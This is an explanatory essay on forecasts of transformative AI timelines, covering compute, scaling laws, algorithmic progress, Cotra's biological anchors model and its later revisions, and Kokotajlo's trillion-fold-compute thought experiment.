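# Arguments for short AI timelines, and whether current machine learning methods can reach transformative AI

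## What is in dispute: transformative AI, computing power and algorithms

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society differ by decades. Some people expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, while others who have seen the same models and test results expect nothing like it before the middle of the century. The difference often depends on whether they think current methods are enough to bring about such a change. If they are, developers mainly need more computing power, more data and steady refinement of those methods. Otherwise, someone must first invent something new, and forecasters have much less evidence to work from.

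In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe whether current methods are enough as "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. They sort forecasters into three camps. Those who think current designs will be enough, with incremental improvements, expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are still missing expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think today's methods will run into fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. The camps are idealised and the dates are the reviewers' own rough summary (language models drafted most of the prose, which the researchers then checked), so they are a better guide to whether doubts about current methods go with later dates than to how much later those dates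 are. Some of the spread also comes from people using the same words for different things. But Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### What would count, and by when

The term *transformative AI* (TAI) comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more concrete version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

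- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* is mainly meant to stress how large a change the term implies, compared with looser talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

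LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on that discussion forum, defines transformative AI by its effects on the economy, state power and international security. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are related terms that describe what a system can do. AGI usually means a system that can perform most or all intellectual work about as well as people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

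AI could transform society without matching every human ability. Karnofsky imagines systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up science enormously, while lacking many abilities that humans have. An AGI that exists only inside its developer's laboratory, on the other hand, has not yet transformed society. The choice of target can change a forecast greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Most published forecasts concern AGI or something close to it, but they are still relevant to transformative AI, because a machine that could do most human work would very likely transform society once people used it.

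In this debate, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2050 has a median of 2036 and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never. If 2037 came without transformative AI, that would be only weak evidence against their forecast. A timeline is "short" if much of the probability falls within about ten years, though there is no agreed cut-off. In 2016, Karnofsky gave only one such probability, at least 10% within twenty years. That is not a short timeline, but he thought the probability was high enough to make AI a major priority for a grant-maker.

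### Training, FLOP and scaling laws

The systems in question are mostly neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a language model begins with random parameters. The computer feeds in a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The computer then calculates an error, called the loss, which is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. It uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. The computer makes all those small changes, moves to the next batch of text, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Programmers do not write grammar or facts into the network by hand.

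A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A network with 100 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the 10^23 that Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) gives in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need nearly six years to finish, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

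The "OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so twelve of them make a factor of a trillion. Forecasters use these units because the quantities they track grow by multiplication. Developers also use compute after training, by letting a finished model work for longer on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread, but most timeline arguments that start from compute count the training run.

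What makes compute interesting to a forecaster is the scaling law, an empirical formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. In its simplest form it is

L(C) = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 29%. Each further improvement takes far more compute than the one before, but a developer can estimate the improvement before paying for it. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data, and the compute formula assumes that both grow with compute. Sarma and colleagues report that these laws have held over several orders of magnitude. They trace the laws for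 language models to work by Kaplan and others in 2020 and Hoffmann and others in 2022.

Such a law is not enough to forecast transformative AI, for two reasons. First, developers may run short of data. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032, and whether synthetic text can fully replace it is an open question. Second, the law predicts a model's loss, which matters only as an indicator of what the model can do. Researchers have reported abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, and that they smooth out when one scores the probability the model gives to the right answer. Their argument does not establish what loss, if any, corresponds to being able to do a scientist's job.

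### Better algorithms and effective compute

Algorithms improve as well as compute. An algorithmic improvement is a change in method or data that gives the same capability with less compute, or makes a new capability possible. Splitting a fixed compute budget differently between model size and training text is a modest example of the first kind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 3.7-fold gain to one such change in language models.

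*Effective compute* combines the amount of compute used in training with the efficiency of the training method. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP. A year later, its engineers have a method that reaches the same loss with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.5 times less, and they also have four times as much compute. Their new run uses 4 × 10^24 physical FLOP. Matching it with last year's method would have taken 2.5 times as much compute, or 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of four from physical compute and a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms. The factor of 2.5 is the new method's *compute-equivalent gain*.

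Those numbers are close to actual estimates. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year and investment grows about 2.5 times a year. Together these produce the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs. Including algorithmic progress, the paper's deliberately conservative estimate is that effective compute grows tenfold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) made a similar calculation before the current boom. It multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers to get 7.5 million.

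Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than growth in computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of about 240 and the high end to nearly 800 million, so a forecaster who relies on this number should say which estimate it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the result also depends on which older method is used for comparison and how much compute is used, so a single annual multiplier is a simplification.

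Effective compute treats a better method as if it were more hardware. This works well when the new method does an old job with less computing power, but badly when it does something the old method could not do with any feasible amount, because no multiple of the hardware then sensibly describes the gain. The 2020 work on image classifiers noted that new capabilities might represent a hundredfold gain or more, but could not measure them the same way. People who think current methods lack something essential are in effect claiming that an invention of this sort has yet to be made, and that ten times more effective compute a year does not bring it ten times closer.

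### Cruxes, and the shape of a short-timeline argument

A *crux* is a question on which two people differ and whose answer would bring their conclusions much closer together. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's teaching text on productive disagreement, gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class differences. If shown that dress codes do neither, that person may drop the conclusion or discover another reason they had not mentioned. When the same question would change both people's minds, it is more useful to argue about that question first than about the conclusion. It also helps to state the question precisely. Sabien retells a story of CIA analysts who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but had in mind probabilities from 20% to 80%. The claim that current methods are enough to reach transformative AI is at least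 as open to different readings.

Kokotajlo phrases the most commonly discussed crux about timelines as "Can we get TAI just by throwing more compute at the problem?", and he made it quantitative by asking what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. Some people's timelines depend more on other questions. Sarma and colleagues describe economic sceptics who may accept that human-level systems are near, but who expect regulation, reorganisation and the slowness of physical industry to hold back their effects. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, these sceptics can have long timelines whether or not current methods are sufficient. Someone who is sure that current methods lack a necessary idea may still have a short timeline if they expect researchers to find it soon.

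Arguments for short timelines share a common form. They set a bar, some level of compute or ability at which AI would be transformative. They choose a measure of the distance between present systems and that bar. They estimate a speed along that measure, and they give a reason to expect the speed to last. If the measure is effective compute, the calculation is a single division:

years to the bar = (orders of magnitude still to go) ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year)

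If six orders of magnitude remain and one is gained each year, transformative AI is six years away, or twelve at half that rate. A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs puts a probability distribution on each and gets a distribution over dates.

The last part, the reason for the speed to continue, often gets the least attention. If investment kept growing 2.5 times a year for another decade, annual spending would multiply by about 9,500. Sarma and colleagues put the large technology firms' annual spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion, and multiplying that by 9,500 gives many times the output of the world economy. Growth at that rate has to slow, so an argument that depends on it needs either a bar close enough for developers to reach first or another source of speed. Sceptics about current methods object to the measure itself. They argue that if an invention is missing,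 a system can improve greatly on the chosen measure without getting much nearer to the bar.

Arguments for short AI timelines take three main forms. Some forecasters estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and project when developers could afford it, as Ajeya Cotra did in her 2020 Bio Anchors model. Others measure what AI systems can already do, such as how long a task they can complete on their own, and extend the trend. Still others argue that AI will take over a growing share of AI research, so progress will speed up beyond today's rate.

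## Estimating the compute that transformative AI would need

The compute argument for short timelines assumes that computing power will remain the main driver of what AI can do, so that a large enough training run would produce a transformative system. It also assumes that developers will soon be able to afford such a run.

The best-known attempt to estimate both is Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which Open Philanthropy asked her to write, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. She released it as a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had not settled many of the inputs. People have argued about those inputs ever since, and the growth rates have turned out to matter at least as much as the biological inputs.

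### How much compute would be enough

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimates a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms. She combines six hypotheses, each of which uses a biological quantity as a reference point, or anchor. She gives most of the weight to the three that start from the human brain.

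Her central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes that a model built with 2020 methods would be less efficient and need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.

Cotra then estimates the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed might do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centres her distribution on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

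A larger network also needs more training examples. Cotra assumes that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, so that doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples. The cost of each example depends on what she calls the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Put together:

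training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

Suppose training takes a round 10^15 examples, about three per parameter, and the model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The total is then 10^31 FLOP if each example lasts one subjective second, 10^35 if each lasts 10^4 seconds (a little under three hours), and about 3 × 10^38 if each lasts a year. Cotra's medians rise similarly, from about 10^31 to about 10^38, and she calls the length of each example, or horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty.

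There are reasons to expect either end of that range. Much useful work needs only short horizons. In Cotra's example, much of what a model must learn to answer customer service calls is how to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on that with almost every word. But a transformative system may also need to pick up new skills over months, as people do, and natural selection shaped that ability in humans over generations that each lasted years. If developers can only train this ability by giving a model many months-long attempts, training will take an enormous amount of compute. They may be able to avoid this by splitting long tasks into short ones, or by having people judge the model's work before it is finished.

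The other three hypotheses do not depend on this calculation in the same way:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra centres this hypothesis about three orders of magnitude higher, because machine learning needs far more examples than people do.
- The genome anchor supposes that a model could have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, while still running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.
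- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, as a small worm might. Over about 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra ruled out compute requirements below 10^23 FLOP in each one and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for a transformative system, some company would probably have built one already. The adjustment removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis and 10% in the short-horizon one, and hardly affected the rest.

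Her weights were as follows.

| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds or minutes) | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (hours or days) or long horizon (months or years) | 45% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% |
| More compute than any of the anchors implies | 10% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, describes the last 10% as an allowance for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

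The table also shows roughly where the median falls. The three hypotheses that require the least compute account for 35% of the probability. The medium-horizon hypothesis, which Cotra thought most likely, accounts for most of the next 45%, so the median lies within its range, as does the three-hour example above. Her combined median was about 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training run. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the full distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude.

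Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, doubted that the anchors mean anything and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticise, because almost all the computation it counts happens in tiny worms, and it is hard to see why the number of worms should help predict how much compute a training run needs. Averaging several estimates cancels out errors when each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but it does not help if nobody knows whether any of them measures that quantity.

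The evolution anchor serves as a rough ceiling. On Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so if machine learning were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* similarly defends the whole method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This seems a reasonable defence of the upper end of the distribution, but it gives much less support to the median of 10^35, which most of the later arguments use.

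Alexander reports that the model's estimates barely change if one drops the worms and every other anchor, keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The estimates therefore depend mainly on the comparison with the brain, which has its own problem. Cotra estimated the efficiency of machine learning relative to the brain using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

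If he is right, it is unclear which year's algorithms the 10^35 figure assumes. The model needs a base year from which to count algorithmic progress. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a five-year error in the base year changes the compute requirement by a factor of 243.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra forecasts how much developers will spend on the largest training run, how much compute a dollar will buy, and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed. These forecasts give the largest run anyone could afford in each year, measured in effective compute with 2020 as the base year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below that amount. This probability reaches 50% when developers can afford the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP.

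Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was the work on image classifiers mentioned earlier, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 1.3 times a year. She argued that researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score but can't yet measure how much compute it takes to train a transformative model. They might also have to make progress separately on vision, language and movement. Cotra acknowledged that readers could reasonably adjust the figure in either direction.

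The median requirement is twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. If that rate is constant, compute grows by log₁₀(3.6), or about 0.56, orders of magnitude a year, so reaching the requirement takes 12 ÷ 0.56, or about 22 years, which gives 2042. The later data show growth by a factor of 10.7 a year, or about 1.03 orders of magnitude. At that rate it takes about 12 years, which gives 2032.

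Constant growth is a simplification. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, about a decade later than the first of these calculations gives, partly because her growth rates taper. Spending on training cannot grow faster than the economy forever, chips are approaching physical limits, and researchers may use up the easier improvements to algorithms.

Tom Davidson's 2023 revision, published by Open Philanthropy, allows for AI having large effects before it becomes transformative. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the latter would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. Systems between those two points would attract more investment and do some of the research themselves, which would speed up progress. According to Alexander,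 the revision moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist objected that the model's complexity hides a much simpler assumption, that computing will keep getting cheaper indefinitely, as Moore's law implies. If it does, developers will eventually reach any finite compute requirement, however large. Alexander replies that the model is still useful because it estimates when they will reach it. But nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. Alexander thinks this second point was more important, because a complicated-looking model can depend heavily on one or two guesses.

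The XPT forecasting tournament allows a direct test of how much the growth inputs matter, because superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) estimated several of them. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that with their estimates, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With her own estimates, it passes 50% nearly two decades before 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance by 2070, so most of the superforecasters' scepticism must have come from something other than these inputs.

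In a related criticism, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it put a distribution on the compute requirement but used single values for how fast hardware prices fall and algorithms improve. His 2022 adaptation of the model gave a median of 2036. Alexander agrees that the uncertainty was too narrow, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as what he regards as the current median.

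### What the later data changed

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on actual training runs. By Alexander's account of the comparison, effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. Physical compute alone had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3.0. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer and had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

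Cotra's figure of 1.3 for algorithms implies that she expected physical compute to grow about 2.8 times a year. Correcting only the algorithmic figure makes effective compute grow 8.3 times a year, and twelve orders of magnitude then take 13 years. Correcting only physical compute gives 4.7 times a year and 18 years. Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for most of the error in the growth rate if the figure of 3.0 is sound, but researchers still dispute how to measure such progress. Alexander explains Cotra's low algorithmic figure by saying that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

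Alexander says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch's numbers. He concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right, but that one badly estimated parameter made her forecast wrong.

Crox's own calculation gives slightly different growth rates, about 12 times a year in the data against 2.5 in Davidson's model, and it changes two of the model's inputs. Using Epoch's growth figures moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The second change was to the compute requirement, which Davidson's model had set at 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. Crox judged that the best systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and from that he estimated a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude lower. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his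 average was about 2030 once he allowed for growth to slow and considered more cautious scenarios.

Correcting the growth rates therefore brings the forecast to between 2032, using the simple division above, and late 2034. The last few years depend on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024, which Crox says is hard to base on data. He adds that a starting figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially.

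Nobody has trained a transformative system, so nobody knows whether 10^35 is the right requirement, or even close. Alexander says that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go, but that doesn't test the requirement itself. He also argues that the choice between horizons of seconds, weeks or years matters little when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross. On Cotra's figures, though, that choice covers about seven orders of magnitude, which is nearly seven years of growth at 10.7 times a year and more than twelve at 3.6. That is most or all of the gap between expecting transformative AI in 2030 and expecting it in 2040.

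Some readers of Alexander's essay suspected that Cotra had started from her conclusion. They thought a date in the 2050s had sounded reasonable in 2020, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else to keep that date. The model certainly left room for adjustment, since in 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040 through several changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that Cotra had very little choice about algorithmic progress itself, because there was almost no other research to use. Neither side can prove its case, but the dispute suggests giving less weight to the model's headline date than to its separate inputs, which can be checked against later data.

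The record since 2020 largely supports the premise that compute is the main driver of progress. Alexander points out that the scaling laws have mostly held and that nothing has replaced the basic approach. But by his figures, physical compute accounts for only a little over half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and better algorithms account for the rest.

Critics also pointed to test-time compute, which is compute used after training. They noted that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Some recent progress therefore came from something Cotra's model did not measure. Alexander agrees that the trend changed, but thinks the change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Others add that running a model for longer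 on a question soon costs more than hiring a person to answer it, which limits how much test-time compute developers can use.

### How long compute can keep growing

The compute argument also depends on training compute growing until it reaches the amount transformative AI would need. In early 2025, drawing partly on Epoch's work, Crox estimated how large a training run could get. He put the limit from electricity at about 10^29 FLOP, from chip production and data at about 10^30, and from communication between chips at about 10^31. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting from GPT-4's release, growth at the current rate of about fourfold a year would bring the largest run to the electricity limit in about 2029, and to the chip and data limits in 2030 or 2031. Crox expected most of these limits to take effect after 2030.

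Crox expected the data centres that train the leading models of 2027 to draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, and few sites can supply much more. Developers can partly get around the power limit by spreading one training run over several sites. The limit on communication between chips is harder to avoid, because the chips in a run have to exchange results at every step, and beyond some point adding more chips mostly increases the time they spend waiting.

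Chip production also limits how fast AI compute can grow. As of early 2025, the AI boom had not much increased the world's output of semiconductors, and AI developers were getting more chips mainly by taking a larger share of that output. This can produce very fast growth for a few years, but once the share is large, AI compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories and improves its chips. Davidson's model includes such a cap. With its original settings, training uses at most 10% of the world's computing power, and physical compute grows only about 25% a year after about 2029.

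If developers increase parameters and text in equal proportion, a training run with a hundred times as much compute needs only ten times as much text. But people do not write ten times as much every few years, so Crox's estimate depends on how far developers can use other kinds of data or text that models generate.

Money may matter as much as any of these. Crox estimated that growth could continue at its current pace only until about 2030. After that, he estimated, each leading company would have to spend about $600 billion, about half of it on data centres to train its next generation of models and half on running those models for customers. For comparison, Sarma and colleagues put AI infrastructure spending by all the large technology firms together at more than $300 billion a year.

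Companies can enlarge their biggest training runs by giving them a greater share of existing chips. Crox later noted Epoch's estimate that training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, cost about $400 million, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. If the largest run takes only about 6% of a company's compute budget, the company can make that run several times larger without buying more chips. It can do this only once, and it would have fewer chips left for research and for serving customers. Developers can also run training for longer, but they cannot keep lengthening runs every year.

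Investors might also lose patience well before growth in compute reaches any physical limit. In the discussion of his essay, Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two, because a company as rich as Google could hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. A reader replied that chip makers would then stop building new factories, so new compute each year would stay about the same instead of multiplying. The reply seems stronger, because this argument depends on growth in compute and not just on somebody still being willing to train large models.

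These limits can be compared with Cotra's median requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If electricity supply limits the largest training run in 2030 to 10^29 FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they will be about 59,000 times more efficient by then. The run would be equivalent to about 6 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a little over one order of magnitude short of the median. Even if physical compute then stopped growing, algorithmic progress at the same rate would close the gap in less than three years, provided that researchers did not need ever more hardware for their experiments. At the rate of 1.3 times a year that Cotra assumed, the same run would be equivalent to only about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, and closing the gap would take more than forty years.

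## Kokotajlo's question: would a trillion times more compute be enough?

Kokotajlo fixed the amount of compute and asked what developers could build with it, whereas Cotra had estimated how much compute a transformative model would need. After reading her report several times and trying different settings in her spreadsheet, he concluded that his biggest disagreement with her was over that estimate. In March 2021 he published a thought experiment that let people form their own view of the compute requirement without studying her report.

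### A question with a number in it

Unlimited compute would trivially be enough. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, and developers could keep trying designs until one worked. Someone who thinks today's methods are hopeless can accept this. The disagreement is about whether a large but not absurd amount would be enough, and Kokotajlo proposed to define that as 10^35 FLOP or less, using the ideas of 2020.

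Kokotajlo chose 10^35 because it is roughly Cotra's median, so she in effect gives a 50% probability that it would be enough. Anyone who gives a different probability can put it into her model and see how the dates change. He suggested that people who agree about 10^35 argue about another threshold instead, either 10^29 if they think 10^35 is plenty or 10^41 if they doubt it is enough. Cotra estimates that 10^41 is enough to rerun evolution without any shortcuts.

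To help readers imagine so much compute, Kokotajlo supposes that a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens, but DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP for their versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3 instead of 10^23. Ordinary research projects that would have used 10^20 FLOP use 10^32, a billion times the compute used for the real GPT-3.

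He then asks what AI projects could build in this world, and how likely transformative AI would be to appear there by the end of 2020. He asks readers to ignore side effects, such as people taking AI safety more seriously or deciding, after meeting a fairy, that they live in a simulation.

### The five projects

Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, offers five answers to the question of what could be built. He warns that he is not an AI scientist and probably overestimates some things and underestimates others.

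**OmegaStar** would be a version of AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, roughly a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain, so OmegaStar would have about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Kokotajlo estimates that it would need at most 10^30 FLOP to play StarCraft as well as AlphaStar did. Developers would then train it for equally long on each of the roughly 30,000 games in the Steam online store. That comes to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34. With the remaining compute, they would train it to predict text, images and video, and let billions of people talk to it.

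The cost estimate assumes that a larger network needs no more practice than a small one to reach the same skill. Kokotajlo notes that this holds for transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, but that some people he consulted feared larger game-playing networks might learn worse. The more important assumption is that practice on thousands of games would teach general skills that work outside games, which researchers call transfer learning. Without it, OmegaStar would be extraordinarily good only at video games.

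**Amp(GPT-7)**, where "Amp" is short for amplification, begins with a transformer that has 10^17 parameters. Developers train it on 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. Both numbers are several hundred thousand times GPT-3's. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Developers then combine many calls to the model into a kind of bureaucracy. Some calls split a task into parts, others do the parts, and others combine the results. A fact-checking routine, for example, might extract the claims from an article, write a search query for each one and compare the results. Developers create 50,000 of these bureaucracies, run each for 100 million calls, copy and vary the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

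Kokotajlo estimates that the search would take about 10^35 FLOP, but that depends on some generous assumptions. A reader pointed out that running a model takes only about two FLOP per parameter per token (training takes another four), which cuts the estimate to 5 × 10^34. The same reader noticed that the estimate allows only one token per call. If a call takes a thousand tokens, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the whole budget, and developers would have to make the search much smaller. The project mainly depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold, and on short, competent steps adding up to competent work over months or years.

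**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, is for people who suspect that neural networks lack some special ingredient. Developers build a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds, and let them evolve until intelligence appears. Cotra estimates that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, so the simulation must be a million times more efficient than evolution was. Kokotajlo thinks this is plausible because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. The designers could start with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two orders of magnitude. They could also reduce the food that big brains require and breed directly for intelligence, for instance by placing monoliths around the world that give food to creatures that solve puzzles.

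We can only guess whether these shortcuts would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a million. He cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom and Carl Shulman of 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, and at the top of that range the designers would need to reduce the compute by a factor of 10^16. Cotra's figure also covers only the creatures' nervous systems, so simulating realistic physics in the virtual world would take additional compute.

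**Skunkworks** uses the compute for engineering. A program proposes designs, simulates them, varies the best ones and repeats. NASA has flown antennas designed this way. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a pair a contractor had designed by conventional methods. Kokotajlo imagines giving each simulation a million times more compute and searching through 1,000 versions of a design over 1,000 generations, which together use up the factor of a trillion. He gives no total in FLOP and says he is not sure the project would be a big deal, though he mentions that it might help people design nanomachines and weapons of mass destruction. The proposal depends on simulation being what limits engineers. A commenter with aerospace experience replied that for many problems, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, engineers are short of good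 experimental data.

**Neuromorph** is a rough copy of a brain. Developers scan a person's brain, build a simulation that resembles the scan, and fill in what the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible details. A detailed model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second, so a whole brain takes about 10^17 FLOP per simulated second, or somewhat less than 10^25 FLOP per simulated year. The first attempt would probably produce gibberish, so a search adjusts the details over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each living for a year, for a total of 10^35 FLOP. The project works only if the search can find the details the scan missed.

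One commenter asked why nobody had done this for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The commenter calculated that 100 generations of 100 worms, each living for a day, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, while a human has far too many neurons for that. He added that he wanted something that worked, even if it did not behave like the original animal. But he had not read the research on simulated worms, and he lowered his confidence in Neuromorph, which he already considered the least likely of the five to succeed. The commenter expected every such project to run into details that nobody can foresee by reasoning alone, which seems a fair worry about all five.

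### From a probability to a date

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that transformative AI would appear in this world by the end of 2020. Based only on his own reasoning (his "inside view"), he would say 99%, because he could think of hardly any plausible way that all five projects, and everything else people might try, would fail. He lowered the estimate to allow for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Most readers who answered his poll agreed with him, which he found surprising because he had expected many answers of 10%, 20% or 50%. The respondents had chosen to read a long post about AI timelines, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general would say.

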